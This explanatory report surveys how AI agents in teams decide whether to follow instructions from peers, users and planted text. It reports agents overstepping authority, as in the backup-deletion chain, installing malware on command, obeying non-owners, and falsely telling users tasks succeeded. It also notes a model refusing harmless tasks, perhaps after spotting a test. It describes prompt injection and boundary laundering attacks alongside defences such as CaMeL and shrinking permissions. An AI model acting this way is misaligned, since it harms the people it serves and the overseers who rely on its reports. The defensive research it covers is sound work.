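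Legal questions with definite answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model.

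A vote can't produce the right answer if no model gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test, 7.9% in a programming test and 12.7% in a science test without multiple-choice options. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3% for mathematics, so measuring pairs can greatly understate how often a whole group fails. But the 5.2% represents only 17 questions, some of which could be faulty.

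Models' confidence may not expose these errors either. In a small comparison of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it.

Choosing a checker from another model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so measuring each checker's accuracy helps an organisation more than using models from more companies.

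A better measure of how models differ may help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to ordinary chat questions. Answers that compress well together share more patterns. After allowing for length and similar features, models whose answers had less in common were less likely to make the same mistakes on other tests. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

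In all these measurements, the models judged questions without running anything or looking anything up. To reduce correlation, Han recommends using outside evidence and tools as well as other models. Five agents that read the same post about the library fix may all find its explanation plausible, but one clean build with the latest release shows whether that release causes the error.

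## Deciding whether to follow an instruction from another agent

An agent that reads "run this command" has to decide whether the sender is allowed to give that instruction and whether its own principal would want it carried out. No test can show whether the agent should obey, in the way that a clean build can show whether a library causes an error.

The two answers can differ. A lead agent entitled to assign work may misunderstand the job and ask for something the principal would never want, while a stranger's post may recommend exactly what the principal does want. The agent reading that post can act on it, but its authority to do so comes from its principal, who asked it to repair the build, not from the stranger.

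### How authority grows along a chain

When one agent delegates a task to another, it also passes on some authority to act. Suppose Priya, who runs a company's test server, gives a job to agent A. A passes part of the job to agent B, and B passes part of that to agent C.

1. Priya tells A: "Free up space on the test server, but keep anything we can't recreate."
2. A tells B: "Free up space on the test server." Priya's condition has disappeared, although A has said nothing false.
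3. B sees that old backups fill most of the disk, but it has no permission to delete them. It tells C, which manages backups for the whole company: "Priya wants the old backups deleted. Approved."
4. C confirms that B sent the message, that the disk is nearly full and that C has permission to delete backups. It deletes the old backups on every server.

Priya's permission to tidy one server has turned into permission to destroy backups across the company. A left out a limit, and B presented its guess about Priya's wishes as her decision. A signature on B's message would prove that B wrote "approved", but not that Priya approved anything.

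*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a term from management research for behaviour like C's. A worker's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev et al. argue that for current models this zone covers any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so small misunderstandings can pass through many agents in a chain before one objects.

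### The confused deputy

C is a confused deputy, a program that someone else causes to misuse its legitimate powers. The idea goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The company had deliberately denied B permission to delete backups, but this didn't protect the backups, because B could ask C to delete them.

C checked its own permissions, which were valid. It should have checked whether Priya had given permission to delete those backups. B meant no harm here, but C would have done the same if an attacker's text had misled B.

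### How often agents obey

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malicious software when told to. Seventeen did so when a user asked, 15 when the command was in a document they had looked up, and all 18 when the command came from another agent.

The evidence that models trust peers more than users is weaker than these totals suggest. Only one model refused the user but obeyed the peer, while three refused the document but obeyed the peer. A model counted as vulnerable if it installed the software once in up to 18 attempts, so "all 18" does not mean the models always obeyed. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their instructions barely mentioned security.

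Five of the models that obeyed the user had recognised the command as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it, which is the mistake C made with the backups.

Newer models are less likely to follow text that looks like an attack, but they still often follow ordinary requests from people with no authority. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as making payments and changing passwords. Some versions of the tasks included a message from the user's friend, relative or colleague asking to change the task, some included an instruction planted in a record, and some included both along with other hazards. In the versions with both, agents followed the person's request in 46.2% of the runs in which they read it, and the planted instruction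 in 19.5%.

Agents obeyed requests that moved money or passwords about as often as requests that were easy to undo. When the person's message was the only hazard, 53% of the agents that read it acted on it and told the user the task had succeeded. Fewer than 2% stopped and said they could not finish.

The agents were instructed never to ask for confirmation, which may have raised these rates, but also to do only what the user explicitly asked. All the senders were people, and Lia and Dipta leave requests from other agents to future work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside simulated apps, where agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners and in one case disclosed 124 email records.

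An agent that scores well on a standard security test may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Lia and Dipta ran a small trial with three recent models on ten tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. The test's own attack failed in all 120 runs, but a plain request from someone in the user's life succeeded in 82 of 120.

An agent's rank may also affect whether it follows an instruction. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied with unsafe requests from other agents more often when they had lower status than the requester. Many sub-agents are in this position because they take orders from a lead agent.

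### Ranking sources and treating posts as data

Developers train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. The developer's rules and the user's requests normally outrank anything the model finds in a web page or file.

Another agent's place in this ranking is less clear. In many teams, the software delivers the lead agent's message to a sub-agent as if it came from a user. B's message to C would then rank as high as a message from Priya. A more useful ranking would depend on whose authority the message carries and what that authority covers. Training also reduces, but does not eliminate, the chance that an agent obeys the wrong source.

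A stricter approach is to treat everything a peer writes as data. *AIRGuard* (2026) states the rule as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." Before an agent acts, separate software checks who authorised the action, how far the source and the target can be trusted, and what the action is likely to do. C could still learn from B's message that the disk is full, but it would need permission from somewhere else to delete the backups. But broad rules can also block legitimate work.

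### Permissions that shrink

Permissions can limit the damage even when an agent believes the wrong message. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. If P_A, P_B and P_C are the permissions that A, B and C have for one job, then

P_C ⊆ P_B ⊆ P_A

This means that B's permissions are all among A's, and C's are all among B's. For Priya's job, they might look like this:

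| Agent | Permission for this job |
|---|---|
| A | Read the test server, and delete files in its "temp" and "cache" folders, until 6 pm |
| B | Read and delete files in "cache", until 6 pm |
| C | List the files in "cache", until 6 pm |

Each agent would receive its permission as a digital token. It could add restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove any. C then could not delete backups for this job, although it may delete them for other jobs. This works only if the software checks the token that came with the request. If it checks C's general permissions instead, C is a confused deputy again.

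Lupinacci and colleagues provide some evidence that narrow tools help. They gave three of their models a tool meant only for a simple network test, and none carried out the malicious command when a peer sent it. All three carried it out when they had a different tool with more options. A company therefore has to check everything a tool can do, including functions it never intended agents to use.

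Permissions cannot settle every case. B is allowed to delete files in "cache", but one of them might hold results that took another team a week to compute. Priya said to keep anything that was hard to recreate, and a list of folders does not show which files those are.

### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, prevents text that an agent reads from adding steps to its plan. It divides the agent's work between two models and a program:

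1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails, web pages or files the task involves. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no tools, so it cannot act on anything it reads.
3. An interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds formal checks of the plan, explains, the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies the company's rules and allows or refuses the call.

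Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the notes, summarise them, and send the summary to Julie. If the notes also contain an instruction to email a stranger, the program has no step for that. False content in the notes could still distort the summary, because CaMeL does not detect it.

For the library fix, a planning model could write a program that searches the board for posts about the error, extracts a package name and version, and installs that version if the package is on the company's approved list. The program takes only these two values from the post and does not follow any instructions in it. It would reject the malicious package, whose name is not on the list, but it could still install the outdated release.

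### What happens when CaMeL agents work together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a team of agents can be unsafe even if every agent uses CaMeL. In the paper's example, a user asked a lead agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database in which someone had planted an instruction, and another agent sent messages.

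The planted text never reached the planning models of the lead and the database agent. But the lead's program put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planning model treated the planted instruction as legitimate and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

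Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other contains values from tools, which the planning model cannot access. Each value is sent with a record of its origin, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on tool output.

They tested the method on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without CaMeL and how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

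| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

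Putting CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

Teams using multi-CaMeL completed considerably fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on the original, single-agent AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but in these teams even GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, which fits some of their results better than others. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in the AgentDojo test, perhaps because it recognised a security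 test. On the 45 tasks unaffected by refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL had drawbacks but no measurable benefit for that model in this test. However, the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model.

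Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to choose every step before it saw any data, so it could not add a step when a result required one. It also could not detect bad answers. When some agents could not find data for the requested machine or dates, they returned data for a different machine or period, and the lead's program continued. Hiding a post from the planning model protects it from bad instructions, but also prevents it from checking the post's content.

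Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from a single lead. It does not yet cover shared boards or common memory, where an agent may read posts from anyone.

### Skill files

A skill file contains instructions, sometimes with small programs, for a particular kind of task. People and agents publish these files for other agents to install. For example, an agent that often prepares invoices might install a skill file that explains how to fill in several countries' tax forms.

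Treating posts as data does not work for skill files, because an agent installs a skill file to follow its instructions. Once the agent has installed a stranger's file, it follows those instructions with whatever permissions it already has. A malicious author therefore doesn't need to hide an instruction or impersonate anyone, and a harmful step may look like an ordinary part of the procedure.

The main time to check a skill is therefore when deciding whether to install it, and the principal or someone the principal trusts should make that decision. A reviewer can read the whole file, including its programs, and check whether each step serves the stated purpose. The software can then give the skill only the permissions it needs. The invoice skill needs to read invoices and write forms, but it does not need to open the company's passwords. The software should also keep using the version the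 reviewer read, because the author could change the file later.

### Asking the principal

When an agent can't tell whether it has permission, it can ask the user. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared 24 combinations of models, settings and agent software, and found that agents that consulted the user more often before finishing a task exceeded their authority less often (correlation −0.57). Asking may not have been the cause, since a cautious model may both ask more and overstep less. The study also found that agents exceeded their authority more often under harmless-looking pressure than under malicious instructions, so an agent that asks only when it suspects an attack would miss many of the cases in which it might overstep.

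Tomašev and colleagues recommend requiring explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or has serious consequences. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, so agents should not ask about every small step.

If C asks B whether Priya approved the deletion, B may repeat its guess, so C needs to ask Priya through a channel that B cannot alter. The request also needs to describe the exact action, because Priya might approve "continue the clean-up" but would probably reject "permanently delete 214 backups on nine servers".

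### Would this make teams useless?

Agents in a team work by giving one another instructions. If a sub-agent refused every instruction from its lead, or asked a person to confirm each one, the team would be slower than a single agent. Even a carefully designed restriction can reduce the number of tasks a team completes, as multi-CaMeL did.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents settle authority when one delegates a task to another, rather than with each message. The two agents agree in advance on what the task is, what the receiving agent may do and how the delegating agent will verify the result. The receiving agent can then follow instructions within those limits without further questions, and has a clear reason to refuse any others.

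They would also have an agent delegate a task only if somebody can verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent would divide the task into smaller parts until each has a suitable test. For example, "improve the online shop" has no obvious test, but one testable part of it is "make the payment page load in under two seconds without failing any existing tests".

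When A delegates a task to B and B delegates part of it to C, B checks C's work and sends A its own result with a signed record of that check. A then checks B's work and the record. B remains responsible to A for the whole task and cannot blame C. To keep responsibility from weakening as chains get longer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

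With such an agreement, A would have passed on Priya's condition as part of the task, and B's permission would have covered only the "cache" folder. B's request to delete backups would have fallen outside the agreement, so C would have refused it or asked Priya.

This answers the objection better for planned work than for open forums, where a reader has no prior agreement with the poster. On a forum, an agent can still use a post as information and act within the permissions its own principal gave it. Some tasks are also hard to divide into parts that anyone can test. And when A checks B's record, A can't tell from it whether B examined C's work well.

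The agreements take effort too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine, low-risk tasks, negotiating and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth, and they would let agents skip the procedure. They propose their framework without testing it in experiments. *AESP* (2026), which designs a payment system for agents partly around the framework, notes that they leave its implementation open. Tomašev and colleagues also point out gaps in two common standards. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, has no built-in way to narrow a permission as it passes down a chain of agents, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks, accepts a task as complete without further verification.

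## When a check is worth its cost

Before acting on a post, an agent has to decide whether to check it. Philosophers have long argued over whether a listener may believe what someone says without first having a reason to trust the speaker, and engineers who protect computer networks have their own answer to a related question. Both debates help to settle whether an agent should trust posts by default, but the agent also has to weigh the cost of a check against the loss it could prevent.

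### Trust or doubt as the starting point

Philosophers call what people tell one another testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. The first is that listeners have a right to believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid defended an early version in 1764, arguing that God gave people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe one another. Tyler Burge defended a modern version in 1993, comparing the way language carries information between people to the way memory carries it from a person's past to their present.

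The other position, which goes back to David Hume and which Elizabeth Fricker has defended more recently, requires positive grounds for thinking the speaker is reliable. Those grounds cannot rest on more testimony. As Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, Hume still called testimony necessary to human life, and most of the dispute is about how and when to rely on it.

Critics of the first position say it would let a reader believe a random blogger simply because nothing counted against the blog. Critics of the second say it is circular, because a listener may have to ask Bill whether Alice is reliable, and then ask Carly about Bill.

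Both objections apply to agents. A coding agent reading a public forum is in much the same position as the blog's reader. Reid's argument gives it little reason to trust a post, because a poster working for someone else may have instructions to mislead. If the agent confirms one post by reading another, it has begun to reason in a circle. It can avoid this by running the build itself, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's word.

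Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people combine trust with constant, low-level watchfulness, as they do on a crowded street. Walkers trust strangers enough to pass close by, but they track where others are heading and watch more closely when someone looks careless or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues also point out a gap in the idea of trusting by default, because people who examine a claim only when something seems wrong must already be watching for signs of trouble.

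They consider lies a bigger problem than mistakes, because other people's interests rarely match our own exactly. Other people make mistakes about as often as we do, so whether to guard against their mistakes depends on how much time and effort vigilance takes and how well it works.

In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Rose, Borchert and colleagues describe the premise of the security principle called zero trust as "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". Under zero trust, an organisation should assume that an attacker is already on its network, and a request from inside the office should meet the same requirements as one from outside. Older systems tended to trust anyone already inside the network.

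Zero trust covers who is making a request and whether they are allowed to have what they ask for. Like a signature, it doesn't show whether a message is true. Rose and colleagues also want policies to balance security with availability, usability and cost.

Government advice draws on the same principle. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns against implicit trust between agents. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. *When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, advises organisations to assume that they might face attack or manipulation if their agents connect to anonymous parties.

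The philosophers and the engineers disagree less than they seem to. Software can check a signature in about a millisecond and will rarely reject a genuine one, so it can check the signature on every post. Testing whether the library fix works may take several minutes and produce false alarms, so an agent reading the post needs a way to decide when the test is worthwhile.

### A rule for a single post

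The decision depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the post is bad;
- L, the loss from acting on a bad post;
- c, the cost of the check, including any delay;
- d, the catch rate;
- f, the false alarm rate;
- G, the cost of rejecting a good post, such as the time needed to find another fix.

A reader that acts without checking loses p·L on average. A reader that checks first pays c. It also loses L if the post is bad and the check misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), and G if the post is good and the check rejects it, which has probability (1 − p)f. If a bad post causes no further loss once the check has caught it, the average cost of checking is

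c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fG

This is less than p·L when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is its price plus the cost of its false alarms.

For the library fix, suppose p = 5%, d = 80%, c = $1, f = 10% and G = $5. The right side is then about $1.48. If a bad fix would cost $100, the check prevents an average loss of $4.00, so the reader should check. If it would cost only $20, the check prevents an average loss of $0.80, so the reader should use the fix without checking. The two choices cost the same when L is about $37.

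Solving for p gives the share of bad posts at which a check starts to pay:

p = (c + fG) / (dL + fG)

This is about 1.9% when L is $100 and 9.1% when L is $20.

More thorough checks are worth their cost only when the stakes are higher. The procedure by Zhang and colleagues cost $1.44 or $3.92 per task, depending on the model. If checking the library fix cost that much and everything else stayed the same, L would have to exceed about $48 or $110, respectively, to justify the check. However, a higher price does not guarantee a better check. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, their procedure cost a tenth as much as a rival method and improved results twice as much.

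### Ignoring the post

The reader can also ignore the post and look for another solution. This costs $5 if the post was good and nothing if it was bad, or $4.75 on average. The table compares the three choices.

| Loss from a bad fix | Act without checking | Check first | Ignore the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.00 | $1.68 | $4.75 |
| $100 | $5.00 | $2.48 | $4.75 |
| $500 | $25.00 | $6.48 | $4.75 |

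Ignoring the post becomes the cheapest choice when L exceeds about $330, because the check misses one bad post in five and the remaining risk then costs more than finding another fix.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that rely on stored memories. As the possible loss grows, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. If the check costs too much, checking is never the best choice. If the check is perfect and its cost is low enough, it stays worthwhile however large the possible loss.

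In their example, an agent has a customer's address that is sixty days old. It can reasonably use the address for printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so a reliability score for the memory cannot determine whether the agent should check the address.

Wang and colleagues also stress that a check has no value unless its result could change what the agent does. In the library example, even a free check is useless when L is below about $12. Of every 1,000 posts, the check rejects 95 good fixes and 40 bad ones. Giving up the good ones costs $475 and using the bad ones would cost less, so the agent should use a fix even if the check rejects it.

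They built software that applies this reasoning and tested it in simulated environments. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, the software checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

In a separate test on 100 tasks, each run with both current and outdated memories, agents that never checked took harmful actions in 19.0% of cases and completed 35.5% of the tasks. Agents that always checked took harmful actions in 6.3% of cases but completed only 11.0% of the tasks. Agents using the selective software were nearly as safe, with harmful actions in 7.9% of cases, and completed 28.0% of the tasks. The sample is small. The test used the agent's own memories, but a note from another agent can go out of date in the same way.

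### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this problem long before AI agents did. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for inspecting parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it using k₁ for the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ for the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

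This is the rule for posts when the check is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), because the condition then becomes p·L > c, or p > c/L. The cost of a replacement part does not appear in the condition because the factory has to replace a defective part whether it finds the defect early or late.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. Each test cost $0.30 and each repair $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

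The rule is to inspect either every part or none, because every part has the same chance of being defective. If inspecting one part saves money on average, so does inspecting each of the others.

Deming's rule also assumes that the chance of a part being defective is stable, so even when the rule calls for no inspection, manufacturers still need to inspect enough parts to notice a change. Papadakis, who worked in manufacturing quality, found that practice followed the rule in several factory cases. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part, but in several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

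Deming also assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail, and that the factory always tests the product before it leaves. These assumptions fit agents less well. The malicious library fix could pass every later test, so the loss may be much larger than the cost of a repair.

Some agents also post more reliably than others. Factories have the same problem with suppliers. According to Michel Baudin's Blog (2017), they accept established items without inspection from suppliers they trust, and inspect everything from the others until quality improves.

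Doing the same with posters can save a lot. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts come from familiar posters, and 1% of these are bad. The other 100 come from strangers, and 41% of these are bad. The overall share of bad posts is still 5%. With L at $100, checking all 1,000 posts saves about $2,500 compared with checking none, while checking only the strangers' posts saves about $3,150. Even with L at $20, when checking isn't worthwhile at the overall 5% share, checking only the strangers' posts saves about $530.

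### Close votes and unanimous ones

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows when the size of the majority in a vote among agents is a bad guide to which answers need checking. In those cases, an answer that wins 9–0 is not necessarily safer to accept than one that wins 5–4.

In Krishnamaneni's mathematical model, nine agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases they all rely on the same faulty evidence, and each is then wrong 80% of the time in one version of the model and 90% in another. The formulas give the following chances that the majority is wrong.

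| Vote | Faulty evidence misleads 80% of agents | Faulty evidence misleads 90% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the 90% version, a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong than a 5–4 majority answer. Out of 1,000 questions, all nine agents are right on about 121 and all nine are wrong on about 39. Nearly all of the 39 come from faulty evidence, because nine agents almost never make independent mistakes on the same question.

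Krishnamaneni then adds a checker that is wrong 2% of the time and can examine only about a quarter of the answers.

| Which answers the checker examines | Final error, 80% version | Final error, 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes (5–4 and 6–3) | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Those where a check is expected to help most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Without checks, the error is 11.57% in the 80% version and 11.75% in the 90% version. Checking close votes is the best policy in the 80% version, but in the 90% version it is worse than checking at random, and the checker should start with the unanimous answers instead.

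A checker that relies on the same faulty evidence can increase the error. If it is always wrong when the evidence is faulty, having it check every answer in the 80% version raises the error slightly, to 11.80%, while having it check only the 5–4 votes lowers the error to 10.39%.

These results come from synthetic votes, not votes by AI models. They show that a wide majority can hide a shared mistake, but not how often this happens in practice. Krishnamaneni recommends measuring the frequency by checking a sample of answers at every vote margin, including unanimous ones, against answers known to be right. Recording each agent's sources would also help show when nine votes are based on one document.

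An experiment with real coding agents also suggests that what agents check matters more than how often they check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a method in which an agent compares possible next actions before choosing one. Agents that did this only when finishing their work, at 4% of steps, solved 76.6% of the problems, compared with 75.0% for agents that did it at regular intervals, at 21% of steps. The difference in problems solved is small, but the first group did about a fifth as much checking.

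### When a cheap check stops working

A check can lose its value without anyone noticing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a team with three checks of increasing cost: an automated test, an independent reviewer, and solving the task several times. The automated test relies on shared software, and when that software degrades, the test catches far fewer errors.

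In the main version of the model, a wrong result causes a loss of 10 units, and the input to a step is wrong 35% of the time. Each step also has an 8% chance of adding a new error, which a check cannot prevent. A check that caught every wrong input would therefore reduce the average loss by 10 × 0.92 × 0.35 = 3.22 units.

The automated test costs 0.35 units and repeating the solution costs 1.50. Repeating the solution is worth the extra 1.15 units only if it catches at least 36 percentage points more of the wrong inputs than the test does. It falls short of that when the test software works, but becomes the better choice when the software degrades and the test's catch rate falls to a fifth of its normal level.

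The team can't see directly whether the software has degraded, but it gets a warning signal 90% of the time when the software has degraded and 2% of the time when it hasn't. The team can use these signals to update its estimate of the chance that the software has degraded. It should switch to the more expensive check when this chance passes about 34.5%.

In simulations, a team that switched in this way produced wrong results 13.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a team that spent the same amount on a fixed mixture of checks. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information or when the automated test remained the best choice even after it degraded.

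Once the lower-cost test has failed, it may be better to stop checking than to switch to a higher-cost check. If only 10% of inputs are wrong, for example, even a perfect check saves at most 0.92 units, so a check that costs 1.50 units is never worthwhile.

The same thing could happen with the library fix. If the check's catch rate fell from 80% to 16%, it would prevent an average loss of $0.80 at L = $100, well below its cost of $1.48. The company would keep paying for the check and believe it was still protected. One way to detect such a drop is to give the check a known bad post from time to time.

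Anand and Singh describe their model as stylised and do not offer it as evidence about deployed systems. They chose the costs and catch rates by hand. They also treat the share of wrong inputs as fixed, although better checking would reduce the number of errors that reach later steps.

### Estimating the chances

The decision rule needs a value for p, which nobody knows in advance, and an agent's own confidence is a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues found that the confidence recorded for stored memories differed from how often the memories were right by about 32 percentage points on average. Adjusting the estimates using past cases and facts such as a memory's age and source reduced the gap to about 8 points.

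An organisation can estimate p by thoroughly checking randomly chosen posts. If 160 in a row are good, it can be 95% confident that the share of such posts that are bad is below 1.9%, the break-even point for the library fix at L = $100. It has to keep sampling, because the posters and their software will change.

The reader can use its best average estimate of p, even if that estimate is imprecise, because the average saving from a check rises linearly with p. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the reader can use 8%, and at L = $100 it should check.

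The catch rate may be harder to estimate, since results vary widely with the task. The reviewers in Farrag's study caught 99% of buggy programs, but *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that models reviewing finished code for mistaken assumptions barely did better than chance. A check that rejects half of all posts regardless of quality would not be worth its cost for the library fix at L = $100. At L = $200 it would be better than acting unchecked under the rule, but only because the reader would use fewer posts, and ignoring the post would cost even less.

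A check is more useful if it also shows what is wrong. In the same study, telling an agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it in three rounds only that its work had failed.

### Attackers and losses to others

Honest mistakes may be spread fairly evenly, but attackers aim for posts that can do the most damage. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts could each cause a $10 loss and the other 100 a $110 loss, for an average of $20. If 50 bad posts are spread evenly, using all 1,000 posts without checking them leads to a loss of about $1,000. If attackers place all 50 among the high-loss posts, the loss is $5,500. The reader should therefore estimate p separately for high-stakes posts, and use a higher figure for strangers' posts than past samples suggest.

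Attackers also write posts to pass the check they expect. The build test catches none of the malicious library fixes, so d is zero and no value of L makes that check worthwhile. The reader then needs a different check or a way to reduce the loss. If running the command without access to passwords lowers L from $100 to $20, acting without a check costs $1.00 on average, less than the $2.48 for checking first and keeping full access.

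Attackers can also exploit a fixed threshold. An attacker who learns that a company never checks posts with possible losses below $37 can send many that would each cost the company $30. Checking some low-stakes posts at random makes this riskier for the attacker and lets the company see when p has risen.

Finally, a reader may count only its own loss, even though others may use a bad fix that it reposts. With a reproduction number of 0.8, each bad post leads directly to 0.8 more on average. One bad post then becomes five in total, and a loss of $20 becomes $100. That total is large enough to justify a check, even though the reader's own loss is too small.

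## Checking before acting or correcting afterwards

When a check is worth running, an agent can wait for the result before acting on a post, start work while the check runs, or act at once and repair any damage later.

Suppose a check on the library fix takes 6 minutes and the agent has 10 minutes of work to do on its feature. If the agent waits for the check, it finishes after 16 minutes. If it works on a copy of the project while the check runs, it finishes after 10 minutes when the check accepts the fix; otherwise it loses 6 minutes of work and starts again. The check in the earlier example rejects 13.5% of posts, so working ahead takes 10.8 minutes on average, not counting the search for another fix.

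| Arrangement | Delay it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block until checked | The whole check, every time | A checker that is free when the agent needs it |
| Act provisionally while the check runs | Little if the post passes, the discarded work if it fails | Isolation, so that nothing leaves the copy before the result arrives |
| Act now and repair later | None at first, then the time for any repairs | A way to undo the action, and a record of what depended on the post |

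### Waiting only before changes

Blocking adds less delay if the agent stops only before steps that change something. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SpecAgent, in which a small model does the work and a much larger one reviews it. The small model can search and read freely, because the software can delete a mistaken search from its history and nothing else has changed. When the small model tries to change something, such as a customer's order, the software holds the action. The large model then reads the latest steps, keeps those before the first bad one and replaces the bad one.

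In simulated airline customer service, SpecAgent completed 86.0% of tasks, the same as the large model working alone, and took 126 seconds per task instead of 305. Much of the time saved comes from having a small model write most of the steps, so a retail test is a better guide to the effects of blocking. When the large model in that test also reviewed replies to customers, or every batch of steps including read-only steps, tasks took 2.5 to 3 times as long and the success rate fell.

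### Working while the check runs

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts the next steps of a task while an AI reviewer checks the one just finished. If the reviewer changes the result, the system discards the work that depended on it and returns to the last checked output. On three sets of tasks, the final checked answer arrived 22%, 31% and 49% sooner on average than when each step waited for the previous one to be checked.

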